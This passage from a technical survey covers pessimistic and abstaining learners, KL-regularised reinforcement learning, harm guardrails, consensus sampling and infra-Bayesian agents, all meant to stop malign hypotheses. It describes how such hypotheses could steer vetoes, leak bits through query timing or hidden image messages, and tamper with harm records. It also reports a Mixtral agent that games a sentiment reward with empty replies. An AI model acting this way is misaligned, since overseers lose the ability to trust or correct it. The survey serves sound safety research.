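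The algorithm occasionally queries the mentor at random and uses the answers to give more weight to policies that predict the mentor well, which keeps mistakes rare. It then draws a policy according to these weights. To limit the harm from each mistake, it follows that policy only if the mentor took the same action for some input close to the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

This avoids the conclusion of Christiano's hard case, where any mistake could be fatal and the learner had to ask almost every time. If every departure from the mentor's action caused a catastrophe, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs.

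The distance check also limits a malign policy, however much weight it has. The policy can only get the learner to take an action the mentor has taken in a similar situation, so a single error adds little risk. But the class of all programs has an infinite VC dimension, so the theorem doesn't cover a Solomonoff-style learner. Situations that the check treats as similar must also carry similar risk, because a malign policy would look for exceptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm aren't similar, and a measure based on size alone would mislead the learner.

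The number of queries in the theorem grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 queries in a million rounds for one dimension, and about 720,000 for ten. The 2025 successor improves the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2), which gives about 32,000 and 530,000. It also shows that if the learner and the mentor start from the same place and then act separately, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than T. A learner that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided is therefore still compared with the mentor outside the trap, rather than with the best it could do inside. The proof requires perfect judgments of distance, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has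 built.

### Learners that abstain

If there are very many AI systems, there may not be enough people to supervise each one. Liaw and Plaut (2025) therefore remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their learner either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that similar inputs give similar rewards and that acting is known to be beneficial at one familiar input.

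They prove that some caution is necessary. A learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from the familiar point, no learner can do well, because it can't test the policy safely and learns nothing by abstaining. For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and its average shortfall tends to 0. The result assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is in doubt when a car is about to crash or a power grid may halt.

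*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) considers an opponent who inserts inputs into an otherwise ordinary stream. The learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs and measures the variety among its surviving hypotheses. It abstains if either answer would leave more than three quarters of that variety. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so every mistake removes at least a quarter of it.

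Over T steps, the learner abstains on at most two ordinary inputs in expectation, and the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d log T, where d measures the complexity of the hypothesis class. With d = 10 and a million steps, d log T is about 140. This is a good result if each mistake does little harm, but with a malign hypothesis, a single mistake can be enough to cause serious harm.

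## Does the approach carry over to goal-seeking agents and trained networks?

An imitator can do little that its demonstrator wouldn't do. Developers often want more, so they train systems to pursue reward. A reward-seeking agent can also plan for the worst case among its credible hypotheses. But these hypotheses describe the world instead of a person, and the agent has to compare whole plans instead of single actions.

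### A pessimist that pursues reward

Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It keeps weights over a countable class of world-models, and a mentor can act on its behalf. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step:

1. It takes world-models in order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β. These form its top set.
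2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any world-model in the top set gives. A policy's value is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the leading world-model has weight 0.90 and assigns a value of 0.9 to a new scheme and 0.6 to the usual routine. A second model, with weight 0.06, also assigns 0.6 to the routine but 0 to the scheme. With β = 0.85, only the first model counts, and the agent tries the scheme. With β = 0.95, both count, so the scheme's worst value is 0 and the agent keeps to the routine.

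An agent this cautious rarely tries anything new, so it relies on the mentor to explore. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's best worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that value is 0.

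Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both the world and the mentor. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to 0, but they have no finite bound for either. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2. The agent learns to favor the first, however high β is, whereas an imitator would go on flipping the coin.

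Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a twin of that model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The twin's prior weight is c times w, and no observation before E can change the ratio between the two models' weights. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the top set, so every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to define E, or even be able to recognize it. They only need a class of world-models rich enough to contain the twin.

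The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose w has risen to 0.01 after the mentor chose every action for a long period, and describing E adds 20 bits to the true model's program. Then c is 2^(−20), and a 99.9% guarantee requires 1 − β to be about 10^(−11). At that setting, a world-model with a tiny share of the weight can block a plan.

A malign world-model could exploit the veto. It can't make a plan look better than the other models in the top set do, but it can make the alternatives look worse. Suppose its agents want a plan whose true value is 0.1, while the mentor's routine is worth 0.6. The malign model gives the plan 0.1 and everything else 0. The plan then has the highest worst-case value, so the agent prefers it. Even if the agent draws the true models of the world and the mentor, it defers to the mentor only a quarter of the time when the random amount is uniform between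 0 and 2. Each deferral tests the malign model's prediction of zero reward, but the attack may already have succeeded by then. The theorem limits the damage. If the plan would cause an unprecedented disaster and the twin for that disaster is in the top set, the plan's worst-case value is also 0, and the mentor takes over.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers of language models already use a simpler restraint. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model. They hope that a system kept close to an imitator of people won't do anything people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that this doesn't hold for an ideal imitator that uses a weighted average of all programs' predictions.

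Its main theorem again concerns an event E that has not happened before. Once E happens, some policy π earns nearly the highest reward possible while satisfying

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d, measured in bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, U is the agent's utility function, and d is a small constant. The number vξ is the reward that π must beat, multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The bound covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime, however long that is.

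The proof gives every model in the imitator's class a twin that copies it until E happens and then switches to the high-reward policy. If the switch takes 50 bits to describe, the twins together have at least 2^(−50) times the weight of the originals when E happens, because twins and originals make identical predictions until then. A twin behaves outwardly like a malign hypothesis. It would be harmless in a weighted vote, since a share of 2^(−50) changes almost nothing. But an optimizer seeking higher reward can adopt the twin's policy completely for a one-time penalty of about 50 bits, or 0.00005 bits per action over a million actions.

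More training data barely helps, because as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence would be worse. The optimizer would then raise the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the imitator were perfect.

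Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors looked for the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation, while the base model played the student. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1. An empty reply scored 0.5. The agent had a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

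With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, and later ones added almost none. The 10-nat budget was only enough for the teacher to do this in part. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat teacher sent empty replies about as often and the 20-nat teacher sent them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

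A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. It seems very unlikely that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a polite student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. The experiment shows that an optimizer can amplify a simple but unlikely behavior. It does not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and it does not involve a hypothesis with goals.

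The paper's remedy is to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. As long as the true model is in the top set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. In the clerk example, the weighted vote gives the transfer abroad a probability of 0.08, so an optimizer could always make the transfer with a divergence of only 3.6 bits. The pessimistic imitator gives the transfer a probability of 0, so the divergence would be infinite.

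Sometimes no action is acceptable, so the optimizer must be able to stop and ask. A group of separately trained models might be a first step toward a practical version of the pessimistic imitator. But Cohen and his co-authors are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of hypothesis consistent with the data.

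### Letting the most worried hypothesis decide

Pessimism can also be kept out of the agent and put in a separate guardrail, which blocks any action that is too likely to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a guardrail can bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They use the same top set as the pessimistic imitator, with theories in place of models of a person. If α is below δw, where w is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

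P(harm, according to the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) that any theory in the top set gives.

This follows from the theorem that the true theory stays in the top set, because the maximum over that set is then at least the true theory's own figure.

Suppose three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60 that an action causes harm. The weighted average is 0.028, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action if it used the average. With α = 0.01, all three theories are in the top set, the bound is 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the action.

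If the data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can follow a simpler rule. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, here the third (0.018). After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data is enough, and they consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

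They tested the guardrails on a slot-machine game with ten levers and 1,024 equally weighted theories of how much each lever pays. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode, which ended the episode, so reward and safety conflicted. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and the agent often set off an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. The theorem is informative here only if α is below 1/1,024. For larger values, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose real harm probability was one half. As in the travel agency simulation, every theory was a fixed rule, so the test did not include malign ones.

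A malign theory can cause this guardrail to block harmless actions by making them look dangerous, although it can't make harmful actions look safe. When an action is blocked, nobody observes the result that would have refuted the theory, so the veto can last indefinitely. By triggering vetoes of selected actions, the theory could steer the agent toward the remaining ones. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

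They also consider the difference between actual and recorded harm, which resembles BoMAI's problem with the memory cell. One theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm, and no data can distinguish them while the records are accurate. Both theories stay in the top set if α is small enough. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. In practice, however, a trained network would have to estimate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

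### An adversary that picks the world-model

Designers could also search for the worst credible hypothesis instead of listing all the credible ones. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a version in which an adversary trains a world-model to predict the lowest possible rewards for the agent, while still fitting past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model, which the post calls "Adversaryland". The agent becomes more pessimistic as the adversary is allowed to sacrifice more accuracy.

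The post applies this to lying. Suppose every lie in the training data brought the lowest possible reward. The most probable world-model might predict punishment only for lies that people can detect. The adversary can instead choose a model that fits the data equally well but predicts punishment for all lies. An agent that trains in this model learns not to lie. The agent can also try out lies that no human has encountered, because it trains against the adversary's model rather than against people.

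The same reasoning applies to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a "reporter" to say what a system knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. One reporter might translate the system's knowledge honestly, while another predicts what a person watching the vault's video feed would say. Both match the training labels, but a clever thief could fool the second. If the designers keep several reporters and raise the alarm when any of them reports a theft, a theft will set off the alarm as long as one reporter is honest.

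If the adversary can find a plausible disaster behind every action, the agent can't act at all. The post proposes adding examples of actions that turned out well, and being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. It offers no experiment. The argument depends on the adversary finding the worst model that fits, but a real adversary would be a trained network that might miss it. If that network had goals of its own, it might leave out the danger it was supposed to find.

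*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* observes that designs for safer, limited reward-seekers usually rely on some kind of pessimism about unexplored actions. It suggests that more should be possible, because people grow up to be kind without deferring to others all their lives.

### Getting several hypotheses out of one training run

Most of these designs need a weighted set of hypotheses, but ordinary training produces a single network. In the discussion under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Evan Hubinger pointed out that this network may be malign even if the Solomonoff prior is not, because the biases built into network training may have little to do with program length.

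In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2021) objects to carrying the method over to networks. His example is a learner that applies the unanimity rule to, say, 100 hypotheses, which with networks takes 100 times the computation. He reasons that if one training run in ten yields a safe system, about ten runs should be enough, but if one in 10,000 does, the designers need around 10,000. In the first case, ten runs is optimistic, because ten independent runs give a 65% chance of at least one safe network. A 99% chance takes 44 runs.

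The runs are also unlikely to be independent. Demski thinks that whether a system turns out safe depends mostly on the training method, so all the runs would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where one method in ten is safe and every run of a method turns out the same way, 44 runs have the same 10% chance of producing a safe system as a single run.

His third objection is that a benign hypothesis must be in the set and also predict at least as well as the malign ones. He imagines a learner that imitates a woman called Sally. One benign model happens to be accurate about her views on flowers, and a malign model happens to be accurate about her views on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the benign model falls far behind and may drop out. If the remaining models are all malign, they can all give the same harmful answer. An exact copy of a person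 would avoid this, but even 100 neurons with ten settings each have 10^100 possible configurations.

Cohen replied that gaps in knowledge should affect malign and benign models equally. If a malign model contains information about butter but not flowers, a benign model with the same information should also exist, so only the relative weight of the two kinds matters. He admitted that this assumes a search through all reasonable models, and that a less exhaustive search might miss the benign one. Network training is a less exhaustive search, so Demski's objection is strongest for trained networks, the case Demski was worried about.

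Cohen argued that keeping several top hypotheses need not take much more computation than finding the single best one, since that search already examines many others. Demski answered that network training adjusts one network step by step instead of comparing many hypotheses. The earlier versions are similar to the final one but worse, so if the final version contains something malign, the earlier ones may contain its beginnings.

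Cohen thinks any generally intelligent system must be able to generate diverse hypotheses, so the alternatives should already exist somewhere in or near the network. He therefore did not propose training huge numbers of networks. In his view, the theory has reduced the problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, perhaps with some changes to training. Demski asked how anybody would check whether such models agree. Cohen had no method, but he thought the problem was clear and perhaps tractable, and that the best theoretical solution was the most promising place to look for a practical one. He said ten hours of failed attempts would be far too few to give up on it. Demski said people he knew had thought hard about the approach for much longer than that and concluded it was fruitless.

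Demski thought the worst problem was that a malign hypothesis can choose when the learner makes a query, which gives it a channel to the outside world. Cohen estimated that this channel can carry only about 20 bits, because a hypothesis loses its weight after one error, and the timing of a single query within a million steps can convey no more than that. He doubts that anyone could cause a catastrophe with 20 bits.

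Kosoy suggested several ways to obtain rival hypotheses in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, while saying she was nowhere near a solution:

- Start training from different random settings, or add noise to it, and let a population of networks evolve.
- For each prediction, train a second network to give the opposite answer, then compare how long the two took to train or how large their weights are.
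- Use machine learning to search for a suitable learning algorithm.
- Approximate the posterior with a mixture of several models instead of one.

Repeating the training produces a population of networks that reveals a disagreement only if one of them happens to differ at the decisive moment. The second idea avoids this weakness by training a second network to disagree there. If that network fits the earlier data almost as easily as the first, the learner should treat the prediction as uncertain and ask. This requires an extra training run for every prediction, and nobody has shown that ease of training tracks the posterior weight that the theory uses.

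Another proposal is to train one network to decide when to ask. It gets a reward of 0 for asking, a small positive reward for an accurate prediction, and a large penalty for a prediction that greatly overstates the probability of some outcome. But a high reward doesn't show what goal the network is pursuing. A malign network could ask at the right times throughout training and then fail to ask at the decisive moment, with no competing model there to disagree.

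### Sampling only what several models would say

Developers who already have several generative models could combine them without extracting anything, for example by using the sampling rule from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir. As before, a candidate's chance of acceptance is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the k models give it, divided by the average of all k, and the method abstains if it rejects a candidate in each of R rounds. People don't have to inspect the output, which matters because inspection can't detect some dangers, such as a well-hidden message in an image. A model that hides a message in its output gives that output a much higher probability than an ordinary model would.

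For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output.

Take two models that write code, with s = 1:

| Output | Safe model | Unsafe model | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being returned in one round |
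|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.67 | 0.300 |
| Program Y | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.67 | 0.200 |
| Program with a backdoor | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to Z = 0.501. With five rounds, the method abstains 3.1% of the time and returns the backdoored program 0.19% of the time, below the 0.5% bound. Picking one of the two models at random would return the backdoored program 25% of the time.

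If the unsafe model instead gives the backdoored program probability 1, Z falls to 0.001 and the method abstains 99.5% of the time. With s = 1, one hostile model can therefore block nearly every answer, though it can't raise the risk above the bound. Preventing this requires a majority of safe models whose output distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

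The need for overlap is the method's main weakness for long texts. Suppose two models choose each token independently, and their probabilities p and q are similar enough that √(pq), summed over all possible tokens, is 0.99. Over 1,000 tokens, their overlap is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a two-model version with s = 1 would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. The method also discards brilliant answers that only one model would give, which they accept because that model might be the malicious one.

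One test of the method used images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of three sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and for that case the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. The observed rates are consistent with these predictions, given the small sample. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't show how often separately developed models would overlap.

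The guarantee covers one response at a time. An unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits in each response, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds, so leaking a 67-bit card number takes at least 29 responses. The method does not record which model disagreed, so the same unsafe model can leak more bits in every response. By contrast, a malign model in the pessimistic imitator's top set loses weight when the demonstrator's answer contradicts it.

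*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of its algorithm meant to abstain less often. This version stores the rejected candidates and, after the last round, flips a coin to decide whether to abstain. If it doesn't abstain, it takes the s stored candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one to which the n − s most favorable models give the most probability, where n is the number of models. In the two-model example with a fully hostile model, the backdoored program has the highest acceptance probability because the hostile model gives the other two programs zero probability. This version would therefore return the backdoored program nearly half the time, whereas the original would almost always abstain.

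Both methods depend on the models not failing in the same way. If three models each give an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts independently, at least two of them fail together on about 0.03% of prompts. If they always fail on the same prompts, the figure is 1%, and requiring them to agree offers no protection. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to do better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

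## What changes when hypotheses may leave parts of the world undescribed?

Most guarantees for cautious learners assume realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. No program that a computer can run describes the real world that well. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, weakens this assumption. It lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst that each hypothesis allows. The underlying idea comes from imprecise probability, which economists and decision theorists already used, and Kosoy and Appel applied it to agents that learn.

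### A set in place of a single distribution

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For a single yes-or-no event the set is an interval, such as all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. The hypothesis puts no weights on the points of the interval, so the uncertainty inside it is Knightian. The value of a policy π under a hypothesis H is

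V_H(π) = min E_P[U | π], over all distributions P in H,

where U is the agent's utility. The agent behaves as if an adversary picked the distribution after seeing the policy.

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a bet to show how this differs from averaging. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

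Bob is a Bayesian, so he has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Under any such distribution, one answer to the question he hears has a probability of at least one half. He expects to earn at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 by betting on that answer, so he always bets. But Omega has predicted his answer to each question and, if he will get either wrong, asks one of those. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so on average he earns 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

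Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis contains every joint distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, no matter how Omega's choice depends on them. For any pair of answers she might plan, her hypothesis includes a distribution under which she is wrong three quarters of the time, so the plan's worst-case value is at most −$0.475. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she declines.

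### One true regularity is enough

Kosoy gave an example in an earlier episode of Filan's podcast. Suppose every even-numbered bit of an endless sequence is 0, while no program can compute the odd-numbered ones. No computable hypothesis predicts this sequence, so realizability fails. But the set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 contains the true one. An agent that uses this set as a hypothesis can profit from bets on the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

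A Bayesian could fill the gap with a guess, such as that the odd bits are fair coin flips. But Kosoy explained to Filan that errors about the odd bits can spoil what the learner believes about the even ones. Suppose even bits are 1 with probability 0.6, and odd bits are always 1. Hypothesis A gives even bits the correct 0.6 and odd bits 0.5. Hypothesis B gives even bits 0.5 and odd bits 0.9. Each odd bit multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 1.8, while an even bit typically shifts the ratio back by only about 2%. After 20 bits of each kind, B outweighs A by about 85,000 to 1 in a typical run, so the learner is confident in the wrong probability for the even bits.

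Gelb gives a case where a misspecified learner's predictions never converge. The learner assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run.

A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that a learner has to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose it must tell apart two functions of a network, one giving the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But for a network of n points that are all linked, the first function gives n and the second gives 1, so the learner can tell them apart with one question. The reply was that such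 cases are contrived, and that a class of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can feasibly learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

An infra-Bayesian agent normally considers many hypotheses, each with a prior weight. It chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ w(H) V_H(π), summed over all hypotheses H.

If the real world lies anywhere inside one of the sets, and the agent can learn this, it can secure at least that set's worst-case value. The agent can learn this if, for example, there are no traps, which are mistakes it can't undo. That is a serious restriction when the danger is a malign hypothesis, because the agents inside it aim to cause such a mistake. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, when it chooses repeatedly among options that its hypotheses only partly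 describe.

Learning also requires a rule for updating sets of probability distributions. The obvious rule, which applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a ball. The agent wins if the ball is yellow. Otherwise it names red or black, and wins if it is right. The agent wants the best worst-case chance of winning. A plan to name black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while a plan to name red may win with probability only 1/3, so the agent plans to name black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. After the update, the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, and that of red is between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent names red instead.

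The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping, for each distribution, an offset that records the value of the outcomes the observation ruled out. If the urn had no yellow balls, naming black is worth 2/3 and the offset is 0. If it had 60, naming black is worth 0 and the offset is 2/3. The total is 2/3 either way. For red the totals are 1/3 and 1, so the agent sticks with black. Kosoy credits the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

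### How much a hypothesis must still describe

One critic of the theory expects that an agent would still need infeasibly detailed hypotheses to work well. The worst-case rule makes this a reasonable worry. If a hypothesis leaves open what happens after either of two medical treatments, both have the same terrible worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one. To choose well, it needs a limit on how badly each treatment can go, and that limit depends on a great many facts about the world. The critic also considers the worst-case rule needlessly paranoid and expects neither theory, taken in full, to describe how a superintelligence would reason.

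Some useful hypotheses describe very little of the world, though. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines a kind that recommends one action in each situation. Under the hypothesis, if the agent takes that action, the reward plus a score for the next situation will be at least some number c on average. The hypothesis leaves everything else open, including the results of every other action. An agent can act on this without a model of the world, but somebody or something has to find recommendations for which the bound holds.

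### A working agent for simple choices

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented a proof-of-concept agent that stores only the corners of each set of distributions, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new ones. When given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

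The main test was a slot machine with two levers, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better lever can also lose the agent 1,000. The reported losses suggest that this happens with a probability of about 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better but none to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always maximize expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

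| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. Its advantage also depended on the Bayesian's prior being very wrong. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, a Bayesian that knew which lever was better would still avoid that lever if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%.

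In another test, the agent knew only that one lever gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second lever, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

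The agent handles only stateless problems, in which its actions never change the situation it faces next. It also needs a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. None of its hypotheses contains agents who behave well to gain influence later. Its success in the risky worlds depended on designers who knew which question to leave without probabilities.

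### Why a malign hypothesis keeps its lead

An infra-Bayesian agent with a full class of hypotheses puts weights on them, and a malign hypothesis can exploit these as before. Take the earlier example, in which the true program is 500 bits long, the malign one is 490, and the decision is whether to build a machine. Suppose the true hypothesis is now a set. Its worst-case value is 0 for building the machine and 0.9 for not building it. The malign hypothesis gives building the value 1 and not building the value 0. Once the data have eliminated everything else, the shares are 1/1,025 and 1,024/1,025, so

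value of building = (1 × 0 + 1,024 × 1)/1,025 ≈ 0.999

value of not building = (1 × 0.9 + 1,024 × 0)/1,025 ≈ 0.0009.

The agent builds the machine. The minimum inside each hypothesis gives no protection, because the malign hypothesis can consist of a single distribution.

Designers could drop the weights and take the minimum over both hypotheses, but each option would then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent would have no basis for choosing. In a class as large as all programs, some hypothesis predicts disaster after every action. The true hypothesis may become shorter if it can leave distant galaxies undescribed, but it still needs a bridge rule, and malign hypotheses can also leave things out.

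### Deriving the bridge rule instead of paying for it

A second theory addresses the lead directly. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, published in late 2021, Kosoy and Appel have each hypothesis describe the universe from outside instead of describing one agent's observations. A hypothesis is a joint belief, in the infra-Bayesian sense, about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. The belief links the two, so if a computer is running a program whose result nobody knows yet, the number that will appear on its screen is tied to the program's output.

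A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses this joint belief to derive which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.3 probability of being lit and at least a 0.1 probability of being dark. Together, these make up 0.4 of the probability that doesn't depend on the output, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 0.4. If the lamp always lit for 0 and never for 1, the program would certainly be running.

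An agent can use the transform to find itself:

1. It starts from its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action.
2. It picks a possible history, such as one that ends with the sight of a red room.
3. It asks whether, under the hypothesis, the universe would look different if this program responded to the red room by raising the left hand instead of the right.
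4. If so, the universe runs the agent's code on that history, which means that the hypothesis predicts the agent will see a red room.

A hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the camera is or how to read it. The same transform applies to every hypothesis, so it adds nothing to the length of any of them. Suppose the true program's 500 bits include 300 for the laws of physics and 200 for the bridge rule, while the malign program's 490 bits include 300 for the attackers' physics and 190 for their channel. Without bridge rules, both hypotheses are 300 bits long, so the malign program loses its ten-bit lead.

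Kosoy's automaton prior had the same aim, but it kept bridge rules and tried to make short ones less valuable. Here, attackers gain nothing by writing the camera's data into an easily described place, because their universe has to run the agent's code. This requirement also fills the gap that Wyeth describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, which is that Solomonoff's prior doesn't favor data that some agent is processing.

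The theory also doesn't count copies, which matters for simulation attacks. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, and could see no clear point at which one copy becomes two. A physicalist agent considers whether the universe runs its code on a given history, not how many times. In Taylor's example of aliens who build 1,000 predictors for each human one, the 999 after the first would therefore add nothing. But the aliens could still create one branch in which the code reads their message, and the agent would have to take that branch into account.

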